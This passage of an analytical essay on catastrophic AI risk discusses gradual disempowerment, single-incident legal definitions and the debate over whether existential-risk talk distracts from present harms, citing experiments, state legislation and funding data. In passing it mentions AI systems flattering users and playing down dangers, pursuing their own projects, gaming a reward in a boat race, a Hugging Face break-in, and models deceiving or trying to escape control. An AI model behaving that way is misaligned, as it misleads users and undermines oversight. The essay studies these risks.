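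Davidson also tried to make the strongest opposing case, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the dangers, so companies sell it. People gradually come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects. Those who object use less AI, so they control a smaller share of the economy each year. The AI systems don't fully serve their users, though none of them plots against anyone.

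The outcome of this argument hardly matters for a category based on severity. If a few hundred people controlled everything and could ignore the other eight billion, most of humanity would have suffered a catastrophe. It might not be an existential one, since the people in charge could choose a good future, but everyone else would have no way to make them do so.

Davidson also argues that a slow problem gives people time to respond, so most of the work can wait until they understand it better. Similarly, *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that power to weaken along with everything else. A lot depends on which change comes first. Angry voters will be hard to ignore if wages collapse while governments still need human soldiers and officials, but it may be too late for voters to act if governments automate their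 security forces first.

A few people doubt that losing power would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) online post of the paper, suggested that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats' descendants still live in countries that need their work and votes, which is the protection that Kulveit and colleagues fear people would lose. The example also weakens Davidson's case, because England's landowners began the industrial revolution with an enormous share of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning capital at the start may therefore not be enough to keep power.

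### Three meanings of "intertwined"

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that ongoing harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks are "deeply intertwined". Concentrated power, disinformation and automation all do harm already, and they think AI could make each of them so much worse that humanity might not recover. These examples are plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure any of the links, and "intertwined" could mean at least three things:

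- *Early stages*: a present harm is the beginning of a catastrophe, and would become one if it continued to grow.
- *Weakened defences*: a present harm makes society less able to prevent or survive a catastrophe that starts somewhere else.
- *Shared causes*: the same thing, such as a race between companies, produces both the present harm and the catastrophe, and neither leads to the other.

A forged video of a politician could be linked to a catastrophe in three ways. It could be an early stage of a world in which nobody can establish the facts. It could also weaken society's defences, if people who had fallen for it then ignored a genuine warning about a pandemic. Or the video and the catastrophe could have the same cause, if a company released a model without testing it properly and the model was good at both forging videos and designing viruses. Taking down the video would then not stop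 anyone from using the model to design a virus, but a law requiring better testing could help with both problems.

Some first stages appear to have begun. Governments already use AI to track dissidents, and companies use it to replace staff. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests what the next stage might look like. Before workers compete with independent AI, they will probably compete with colleagues who rely on AI assistants. If those colleagues win because they are faster, and their assistants nudge them away from what they would otherwise value, important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

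The evidence that the later stages will follow is much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures in which labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. They also present a model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages today wouldn't prove them wrong. That is a reasonable warning, but it makes the theory hard to test. Most harms also don't grow indefinitely. For example, spam once threatened to make email useless, but filters brought it under control.

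The best evidence about weakened defences comes from outside AI. In August 2003, a few power lines failed in Ohio while a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms. The failure spread across the grid and cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An unnoticed weakness let a local fault become a huge one, much as Kasirzadeh describes. But most people had electricity again within a couple of days.

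Nobody has measured how much AI has weakened society's defences, and how much that matters would depend on the catastrophe. Distrust matters a lot in a pandemic, when millions of people have to follow the same advice, but it would make little difference to an AI takeover that was over in a day. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people who ignore ongoing harms get used to them and "drift into danger". OpenAI's failure to act on the early warning before the Hugging Face break-in may be an example.

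The evidence for shared causes is the most direct. The same basic flaw, a poor measure of what people wanted, lay behind the biased healthcare software, the AI that never finished its boat race and the break-in at Hugging Face. These cases don't prove that the flaw will ever kill a million people, but researchers can study it now and fix it in both small and large systems.

Some present harms share no cause with a catastrophe. A face-recognition program may fail on dark-skinned people because its makers trained it mostly on photographs of white people. Training it on more varied photographs would fix that but would not stop a terrorist from making a virus. The program is still worth fixing because it misidentifies people.

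Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments should adopt broad measures as well as ones aimed directly at existential risks. Safety tests and legal liability for developers are good candidates, because they act on causes that several harms share. The case for subsidizing local newspapers would have to rest on the argument about weakened defences, which is harder to verify. Such subsidies may still be worthwhile because local news is valuable in itself, but they are not a proven way to prevent catastrophes.

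### What single-incident definitions miss

California's definition of catastrophic risk requires the harm to arise from a single incident. The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario would count if a frontier model carried it out without human oversight, but the years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses before it would not. Gradual disempowerment has no such incident, and relative disempowerment might involve no deaths or property damage.

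This is a sensible limit for a law aimed at developers. As Chin notes, no single agent or defining event is responsible for a gradual loss of control. A company can test whether its model helps people make nerve gas, but it can't calculate the model's contribution to a loss of human influence over 30 years, let alone report it to the state within 15 days. Chin thinks much of the protection has to come later, from how society integrates AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs, which is mostly a job for governments.

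The limit makes less sense for researchers, who want to know about every way AI could cause a disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophic risk as the chance of "an event, or a set of related events" that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Their definition includes slow catastrophes, but its death threshold is two million times California's figure of 50, which also counts serious injuries.

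Even that threshold won't exclude everything else unless someone defines "related". Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or 100 million in a little over 80 years. If that total counts as a catastrophe, so does the total from any steady cause of death, given enough time. A lower threshold makes this problem much worse. If a chatbot with 500 million users contributes to a serious injury for one in a million of them each year, that is 500 injuries a year, ten times California's figure. Without the single-incident rule, a similar law for household goods would cover staircases, and California's law would cover the chatbot.

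A wider definition therefore needs other limits. It could set a high minimum for total harm over a fixed period, such as ten years, and require that the harms make one another more likely or more severe. Road deaths would fail this last test, because this year's crashes don't cause next year's. Kasirzadeh's harms would pass if manipulation made it harder to respond to a cyberattack, which researchers could investigate.

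Losses of control need a different threshold, because they may not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls people permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. A parliament that lets AI draft all its laws would not meet this test as long as its members could still repeal them. The Dutch benefits scandal wouldn't either, since the public found out and the government resigned. A state whose AI could predict and prevent every protest might meet it.

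Nobody can be sure a loss is permanent until it is too late to act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures to watch in the meantime, such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They don't know what levels would be dangerous, and they list the search for tipping points among the open research questions. Governments could start collecting these figures now, but they don't yet have a threshold to write into law.

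## Whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms

Watching for a catastrophe, whether slow or sudden, takes staff, money and political will. Since 2023, many critics have argued that the people AI is already harming need these resources more and are losing them. This is the distraction argument, the claim that attention to catastrophic or existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. Evidence could support or refute this causal claim, but at first almost everyone who debated it offered none.

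### Finite money and attention

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, made the most careful version of the argument in the magazine Noema. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, objected to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

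1. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have only so much money.
2. Attention is limited too. People take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects.
3. Making extinction a global priority means giving it more money, research and political time.
4. Some of that will come from work on present problems, such as biased software, surveillance and AI's effects on workers.
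5. Extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely, so this is a bad trade.

Some writers compare AI to asteroids. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on deflecting one because problems such as climate change are more pressing.

How much attention catastrophic risk deserves depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Richards and colleagues think extinction is unlikely because AI will rely on people for electricity, chips and raw materials until the whole economy can run without human workers. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's view that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years might accept the rest of their argument and still conclude that present harms should lose some attention. Calling catastrophic risk a distraction assumes that it doesn't deserve the attention it gets, which is what the two sides disagree about.

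Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may hinder work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". This is hard to accept if attention is finite, since a parliament that spends a session on chatbots has less time for bioweapons. They may mean that work on present harms also protects against extinction, for instance by teaching people to recognise manipulation, while work on extinction risk does nothing for people harmed today. But they acknowledge that research on existential risk can have immediate benefits, such as better ways of detecting manipulative AI.

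A better point is that some rules suit one danger and not another. A ban on publishing powerful models might keep an uncontrollable AI off the internet, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. This conflict between remedies would exist even if everyone had unlimited time.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo thought AI companies would welcome a shift in attention from present harms to extinction. In an essay for Undark, he argued that they have to do much less about a hypothetical threat than about present harms, because reducing bias, job losses or energy use costs money and displeases shareholders. Talk of extinction also makes the product sound powerful. He allowed that people could in theory attend to both, but wrote that in practice "money and attention are finite", and that the word "priority" in the extinction statement seems to imply this.

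Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, made a more political argument in a May 2023 Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said that talk of superintelligence was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", particularly from the fact that a handful of corporations control the technology. Geoffrey Hinton had just told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them most, many of whom are Black, female, disabled or in insecure work.

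The next month Whittaker gave a speech in Berlin about privacy. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, reports that she suspected an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and plans to scan people's phones, which would get around encrypted messaging. She also told Context, a news site, that the industry risked having too much influence over AI regulation, and that meaningful rules would come from the people most at risk of harm.

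The argument is still common. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the timing was suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has a milder view. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that of course we should worry about the apocalypse, but that we also need policies to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

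Calo, Whittaker and Lennard all suspect the companies' motives. Motives matter when deciding whom to trust, but a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it distracts people from present harms. People in the industry also disagree with one another. Agüera y Arcas, who works for Google, argued against the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then at Meta, wanted full attention on existing problems.

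### The argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned versions of the distraction argument they found in the media into a formal argument. Most of the group are academic philosophers, though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, listed in the table below. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The argument is valid, so Swoboda and colleagues test its premises by asking of each effect whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

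| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could support work on both |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and advocate self-regulation | Partly, but many academics and others speak too | Unlikely; they already had money and power | It could |
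| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Probably not | Somewhat, if they played down present harms |
| Politicians write bills about future AI | Doubtful | No; California's governor vetoed such a bill in 2024 | In principle |

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported" but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data might look worthwhile to someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about an AI takeover.

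Some of their evidence soon went out of date. They cited Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias and job losses. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 later that year.

A bigger weakness is that this reconstruction leaves out the best version of the argument. In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues argue from scarcity, which doesn't require hype or scheming executives. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the essay at length, but only for its separate claim that humans would have many chances to stop a superintelligence. They respond to the scarcity argument by saying that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", which is true but leaves open how often they are.

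### Three experiments with headlines

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

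Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

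Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
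| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of getting a change at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass that cut-off by chance even if no headline affected anyone, so they adjusted the values.

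If reading about extinction made people care less about present harms, the changes for immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which is about 5% of the scale's range and narrowly misses significance. Study 3 had more participants, used the same scale and found a small rise, so the fall was probably due to chance. But the two studies weren't identical, since half the participants in Study 2 were British.

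In all the groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is surprising because few if any events would have a larger impact than human extinction. Perhaps many participants gave both a score near the top of the scale and had no room to rate existential harms higher. If so, ratings like these are a poor guide to how people compare harms of very different severity.

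Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is justified, because someone can rate bias and extinction 9 out of 10 each, but a senator with time for only one AI bill has to choose. The researchers also chose the headlines, so the experiments can't show whether stories about extinction push other stories out of the newspapers. Nor can they show how seeing such stories every week for years affects readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects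 on funding, expertise, regulatory attention and institutions' agendas.

### Early evidence on institutions

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on five kinds of evidence from late 2023 about what institutions and the public did. All five are early and inconclusive.

The evidence from policy is mixed. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". But at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international processes and national ones were better suited to present harms. Because the number of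 roundtables was limited, existential risk did take up space at the summit, though the summit might not have been held without concern about that risk.

An analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards examined whether interest in 14 related subjects, people and organisations rose or fell with interest in existential risk, allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and for the linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, by 0.4. The other ten effects were too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence, because news events can affect several subjects at once and most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI.

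Critics of existential risk also gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the spring of 2023 as before, and Whittaker and Bender seem to have gained them faster. But people may have followed them for their views on extinction, in which case the figures are weak evidence of interest in biased software.

Funding is more relevant than follower counts, since organisations need money to do their work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the argument, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some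 of these decisions may have been made before existential risk became prominent, but there was no sudden loss of funding.

The last piece of evidence comes from environmentalism, where people worry about both local pollution and climate change. Air pollution contributes to roughly one in ten deaths worldwide, and some people think campaigners should have given it more attention and climate change less. But rich countries had mostly brought air pollution under control before they began to worry about the climate, so it is hard to say that one concern displaced the other. The comparison shows that displacement is possible, but not whether it is happening with AI.

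### What legislators did in 2025 and 2026

Lawmaking is a good test of the distraction argument because legislators have limited time and keep public records. State legislators in the United States evidently found more time for AI between 2023 and 2025. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, they introduced fewer than 200 bills about AI in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Even if half of the 2025 bills had been about catastrophic risk, the other 600 would be more than three times the total for 2023.

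Most of the growth in state AI legislation seems to concern present harms. IAPP (2026), an association for privacy professionals, describes states turning to separate bills on particular problems, such as AI in health care, mental health and employment. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that represents start-ups, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, of which at least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category.

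*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that 12 states have passed laws on companion chatbots, mainly to protect children. Only three states have laws on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Two of those three, California and New York, also regulate companion chatbots, compared with 10 of the other 47 states. Three states are too few to prove anything, and large states with busy legislatures tend to pass more laws of every kind. But there is no sign that attention to catastrophes kept California or New York from regulating chatbots.

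California is the most useful example, because it was the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. A year later its legislature passed another set of AI bills. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes one of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss workers solely on the basis of software. In mid-September it was awaiting the governor's signature or veto. The bill wouldn't satisfy Mollick, since a company could still replace its staff with AI as long as a human made the decision, but it does address a harm unrelated to catastrophe.

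These figures rule out the crudest version of the argument, that present harms get less attention than they used to, but present harms could still be getting a smaller share of the attention. Suppose a legislature holds 100 hours of hearings on AI, 95 of them about present harms, and a few years later holds 300 hours, 210 of them about present harms. The hours spent on present harms have more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 95% to 70%. The figures also don't show what would have happened without talk of catastrophe. Legislators might have spent all 300 hours on present harms, or they might have taken little interest in AI and held only 100 hours of hearings.

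The number of laws also doesn't show how strong they are. Calo had expected action against extinction to consist of "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations. State laws now require companies to report dangerous incidents, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. These requirements go further than Calo predicted. But Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar earlier ones, which fits Calo's suspicion that companies would get rules they could accept.

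The federal government has probably been a greater obstacle to laws on present harms than talk of catastrophe has. In 2025, Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected (Tech Policy Press, 2026). That December, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws in court and told officials to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Even so, 29 states had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, though Tech Policy Press says there might have been more without this pressure.

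Displacement could also happen through a political bargain in which Congress adopts national rules on catastrophic risk and in return cancels state laws on hiring software or chatbots. People would then lose protections they already have. Critics of the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, objected that it would override state laws. Legislators could make such a bargain while paying close attention to both subjects, so surveys of public concern would not detect the displacement.

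### Both at once, on a fixed budget

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside anticipated the argument that catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms, and answered it in an appendix to their 2023 overview. They point out that scientists study many diseases at once, and that governments can work on climate change and nuclear war at the same time. They add that tackling either kind of AI risk helps with the other because the two are connected. They also cite a report for the US Defense Department which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, so delaying work on catastrophic risk could make AI less safe.

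*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Funding both is harder than caring about both. A medical research agency can fund work on cancer and malaria, but once its annual budget is fixed, an extra million dollars for malaria has to come from something else. The Defense Department's figure makes this competition for funds more likely because it is a reason to spend more on future AI now.

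Britain's AI Security Institute shows how this can happen. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on the most serious risks and not on bias. This is close to what the critics had feared, though only inside one organisation. Fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, remained part of its work. The government also presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth, so concern about catastrophe may not have been the only reason.

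A similar trade-off can arise within a research field. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers should study declining wages and weaker learning, partly because these could lead to a catastrophe later, and not work only on existential risks because those have the highest stakes. A researcher who takes this advice has less time to study rogue AI, but the field can avoid the trade-off by recruiting more people.

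Whether charitable funding for catastrophic AI risk takes money from work on present harms depends on what the donor would have funded instead. Open Philanthropy supports AI safety because it wants to prevent global catastrophes. If it stopped funding AI safety, the money would more likely go to pandemic prevention or global health than to research on biased hiring software. The Ford Foundation already funds work on AI and social justice, so a change in its priorities would affect groups like the Algorithmic Justice League much more.

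Both kinds of work could also draw on the much larger budget for developing AI. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, call for companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and studying its effects on society. The $25.2 billion that went into generative AI in 2023 was more than 100 times the $200 million that the ten foundations promised. If companies moved 1% of such a sum, the resulting $252 million would exceed the foundations' whole promise without taking funding from either kind of work.

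Brauner and Chan also recommend independent audits, which can uncover both a biased face-recognition system and a model that tries to escape human control. They admit that work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk sometimes differ. An auditor with two weeks to examine a model still has to decide how many days to spend on bias and how many on bioweapons. Shared remedies reduce this competition for auditors' time, but only more auditors or more time would remove it.

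### Would the word "catastrophic" make a difference?

Most of this evidence is about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi describe the same headlines as about "existential" risk in some places and "catastrophic" risk in others. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides, including Yoshua Bengio and Hendrycks and colleagues, use the two words interchangeably. Nobody appears to have tested whether people react differently to a disaster that kills thousands than to one that kills everyone.

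Referring to catastrophic risk instead of extinction would answer part of the Noema essay's objection. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could cause "many, potentially even millions" of deaths, for example if someone connected a flawed system to nuclear weapons, and they want this kind of danger to get more attention. They object only to making extinction by a rogue superintelligence a global priority. A category that includes cyberattacks and failures in military software covers much of what worries them, so they could hardly dismiss all of it as far-fetched.

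The argument from scarcity would still apply if the focus shifted from extinction to catastrophic risk, and it might become stronger. A legislator can easily put off thinking about extinction, but an attack on the power grid is easy to imagine and could happen during the legislator's term. A believable danger attracts more time and money. This is probably one reason the three state laws define catastrophic risk by a number of casualties and don't mention extinction.

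The newer word, "catastrophic", also excludes small harms more explicitly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the AI safety community defined its subject as preventing catastrophic harm from future systems, projects on other harms would automatically have a lower priority, and experts on those harms would have no part in political discussions of AI safety. Defining the subject by severity alone would include work on today's systems if they could cause a disaster. It would still exclude research on a hiring program that rejects women, because that harm falls below every proposed threshold of severity. Governments could avoid this by using "AI safety" for the whole subject and "catastrophic risk" for one part of it.

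Whittaker's complaint also applies to the newer word, "catastrophic". A man wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error may lose his job and his home, but a definition that starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries excludes his case. That exclusion is acceptable if other laws protect him and other officials have the money to enforce them.

A better experiment could test the effects of the word and of scarcity together. One group would read about human extinction, another about an AI-aided cyberattack that kills 2,000 hospital patients, and a control group about something unrelated to AI. Everyone would then divide an imaginary $100 million among preventing disasters, correcting biased software, helping people who lose their jobs, and causes unrelated to AI. Because the total is fixed, the results would show which causes lost money and whether they lost more when people read about the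 cyberattack than when they read about extinction.

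## How researchers have received the category

Researchers have criticised talk of catastrophic AI risk from opposite directions. Some think it gives too much weight to disasters nobody can measure and too little to the people AI already harms. Others fear human extinction and think "catastrophic" is too mild a word. Several researchers have also tried to bring together those who study present harms and those who study catastrophes, or at least to measure how far apart they are.

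### False precision and false neutrality

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They write that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to how longtermists and effective altruists (members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good) estimate those risks, and to how much money and influence the estimates attract.

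Some researchers call one problem "false precision". A longtermist can multiply a 1% chance of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future people, and the result will outweigh anything that affects only people alive today. But the 1% comes from asking experts for their opinions and, unlike the probability of a coin landing heads, is not based on repeated trials.

The point about future people doesn't apply to most uses of "catastrophic". California's definition starts at just over 50 casualties, and Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on counting people not yet born. The point about probabilities still applies, since their calculation relies on a guess that their measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

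Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, breaks such guesses into smaller ones. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers for four probabilities, assuming that regulation stays much as it is:

- *A*: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, somebody will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
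- *C*: if so, somebody will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If A is 50%, B is 40% and C is 30%, the bracketed part is 58%. The total risk is then 14.5% for someone who gives our defences a 50% chance of working, 5.8% for someone who gives them 80%, and 0.6% for someone who gives them 98%.

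This partly supports Loi and colleagues, because the answer varies 25-fold with a number that nobody has measured. But it also shows that people who disagree only over D can study the defences instead of arguing about superintelligence. Bengio adds that "uncertain" doesn't mean "unlikely". He thinks people should find out more about a plausible danger before they dismiss it, even if the details are unclear.

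Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers that take many steps. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as an AI takeover, but they say the claim of bias needs more empirical research. Some discount for long chains is reasonable, since three steps with an even chance each have only a 12.5% chance of all happening. But there may be dozens of such chains, and a forecaster who dismisses each as too complicated will underestimate the total risk.

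Their other main objection is to an "illusion of neutrality". A method that compares every other harm with extinction will favour people who already think ethics is about adding up benefits and harms, even if its users never say so. The method relies on multiplication, and it is much easier to multiply deaths than injustice or lost dignity. It seems fair to all sides because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible.

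This objection applies to severity thresholds as well as to longtermism. The Dutch benefits scandal would hardly count as severe under a law that measures harm in casualties and dollars, even though such a law looks neutral. A legislator could answer that laws have to use something countable and that other laws protect people's rights. That is a good answer where those other laws exist and somebody enforces them.

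AlgorithmWatch prefers to start from people's fundamental rights, and develops methods for assessing how a system affects them. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation failed to protect regional candidates. This kind of work is good at finding harms in systems that people already use, but less suited to finding out whether next year's model could help somebody make a virus. Loi and colleagues say they are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods, provided that nobody neglects justice and autonomy, so they may disagree less than it seems with people who test models for dangerous abilities.

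### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) make a more radical criticism, based on the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the wealthy white man, as if he represented all of humanity, and treats Black people in particular as less than fully human. Silva and Oduro think people working on AI safety do something similar when they decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as merely bias. On this view, the racism that justified slavery and colonialism was itself a catastrophe and is still going on.

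Silva and Oduro tested part of this by counting papers. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The model first picked out papers that might be about safety or ethics, then confirmed which ones were and recorded each paper's subject, methods and any statements about race.

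| What Silva and Oduro counted | Papers |
|---|---|
| All papers | 69,290 |
| Ethics papers | 4,226 |
| Safety papers | 2,182 |
| Safety papers on interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 |
| Safety papers on red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 |
| Safety papers on training models to behave as intended | 398 |
| Safety papers on catastrophic risk | 28 |
| Safety papers that mention race | 8 |
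| Safety papers that name Black communities | 0 |
| Ethics papers that name Black communities | 77 |

The zero results partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge this and also looked at the abstracts' wording, which the model recorded separately from the field. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This is better evidence than the zero that researchers themselves don't think of racism as a safety problem.

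Another result is misleading. Silva and Oduro report that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But under the coding rules, mentioning catastrophic risk alone doesn't count as mentioning harm, so an abstract that warned only of an AI catastrophe killing a billion people would be coded as mentioning no harm to people.

The 28 papers on catastrophic risk cover deception by AI (14), tests for dangerous abilities (11), ways of controlling untrusted AI (2) and biological weapons (1). They make up 1.3% of the safety papers and about 1 in 2,500 of all the papers. There were nine times as many papers about race. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, but very little of that growth came from research on catastrophes. Silva and Oduro found this surprising because fear of catastrophe is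 central to how researchers in the field explain their work. The figures also count against the claim that catastrophe has taken over AI research.

The true number is probably higher, because Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears, and gave each paper only one main subject. A researcher who studies a model's internals to detect deception may be worried about an AI takeover, but the paper counts as interpretability. The 28 papers are therefore better evidence of what these conferences publish than of what safety researchers care about.

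Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not how severely. Counting papers can't establish this, because it doesn't measure severity. A fairer test would compare equally severe harms to different groups. A narrower version of the claim seems right, though. A definition that requires a single incident excludes slow harms to people of any race, but if slow harms such as worse medical care fall mostly on Black people, the definition will mostly exclude harms to them, even though its wording is neutral.

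Companies could include discrimination in their frameworks for severe risks. Most of these frameworks have no trigger for it, but Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a review by an independent ethics committee, and the AI company Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms it considers.

### Too weak a word for extinction

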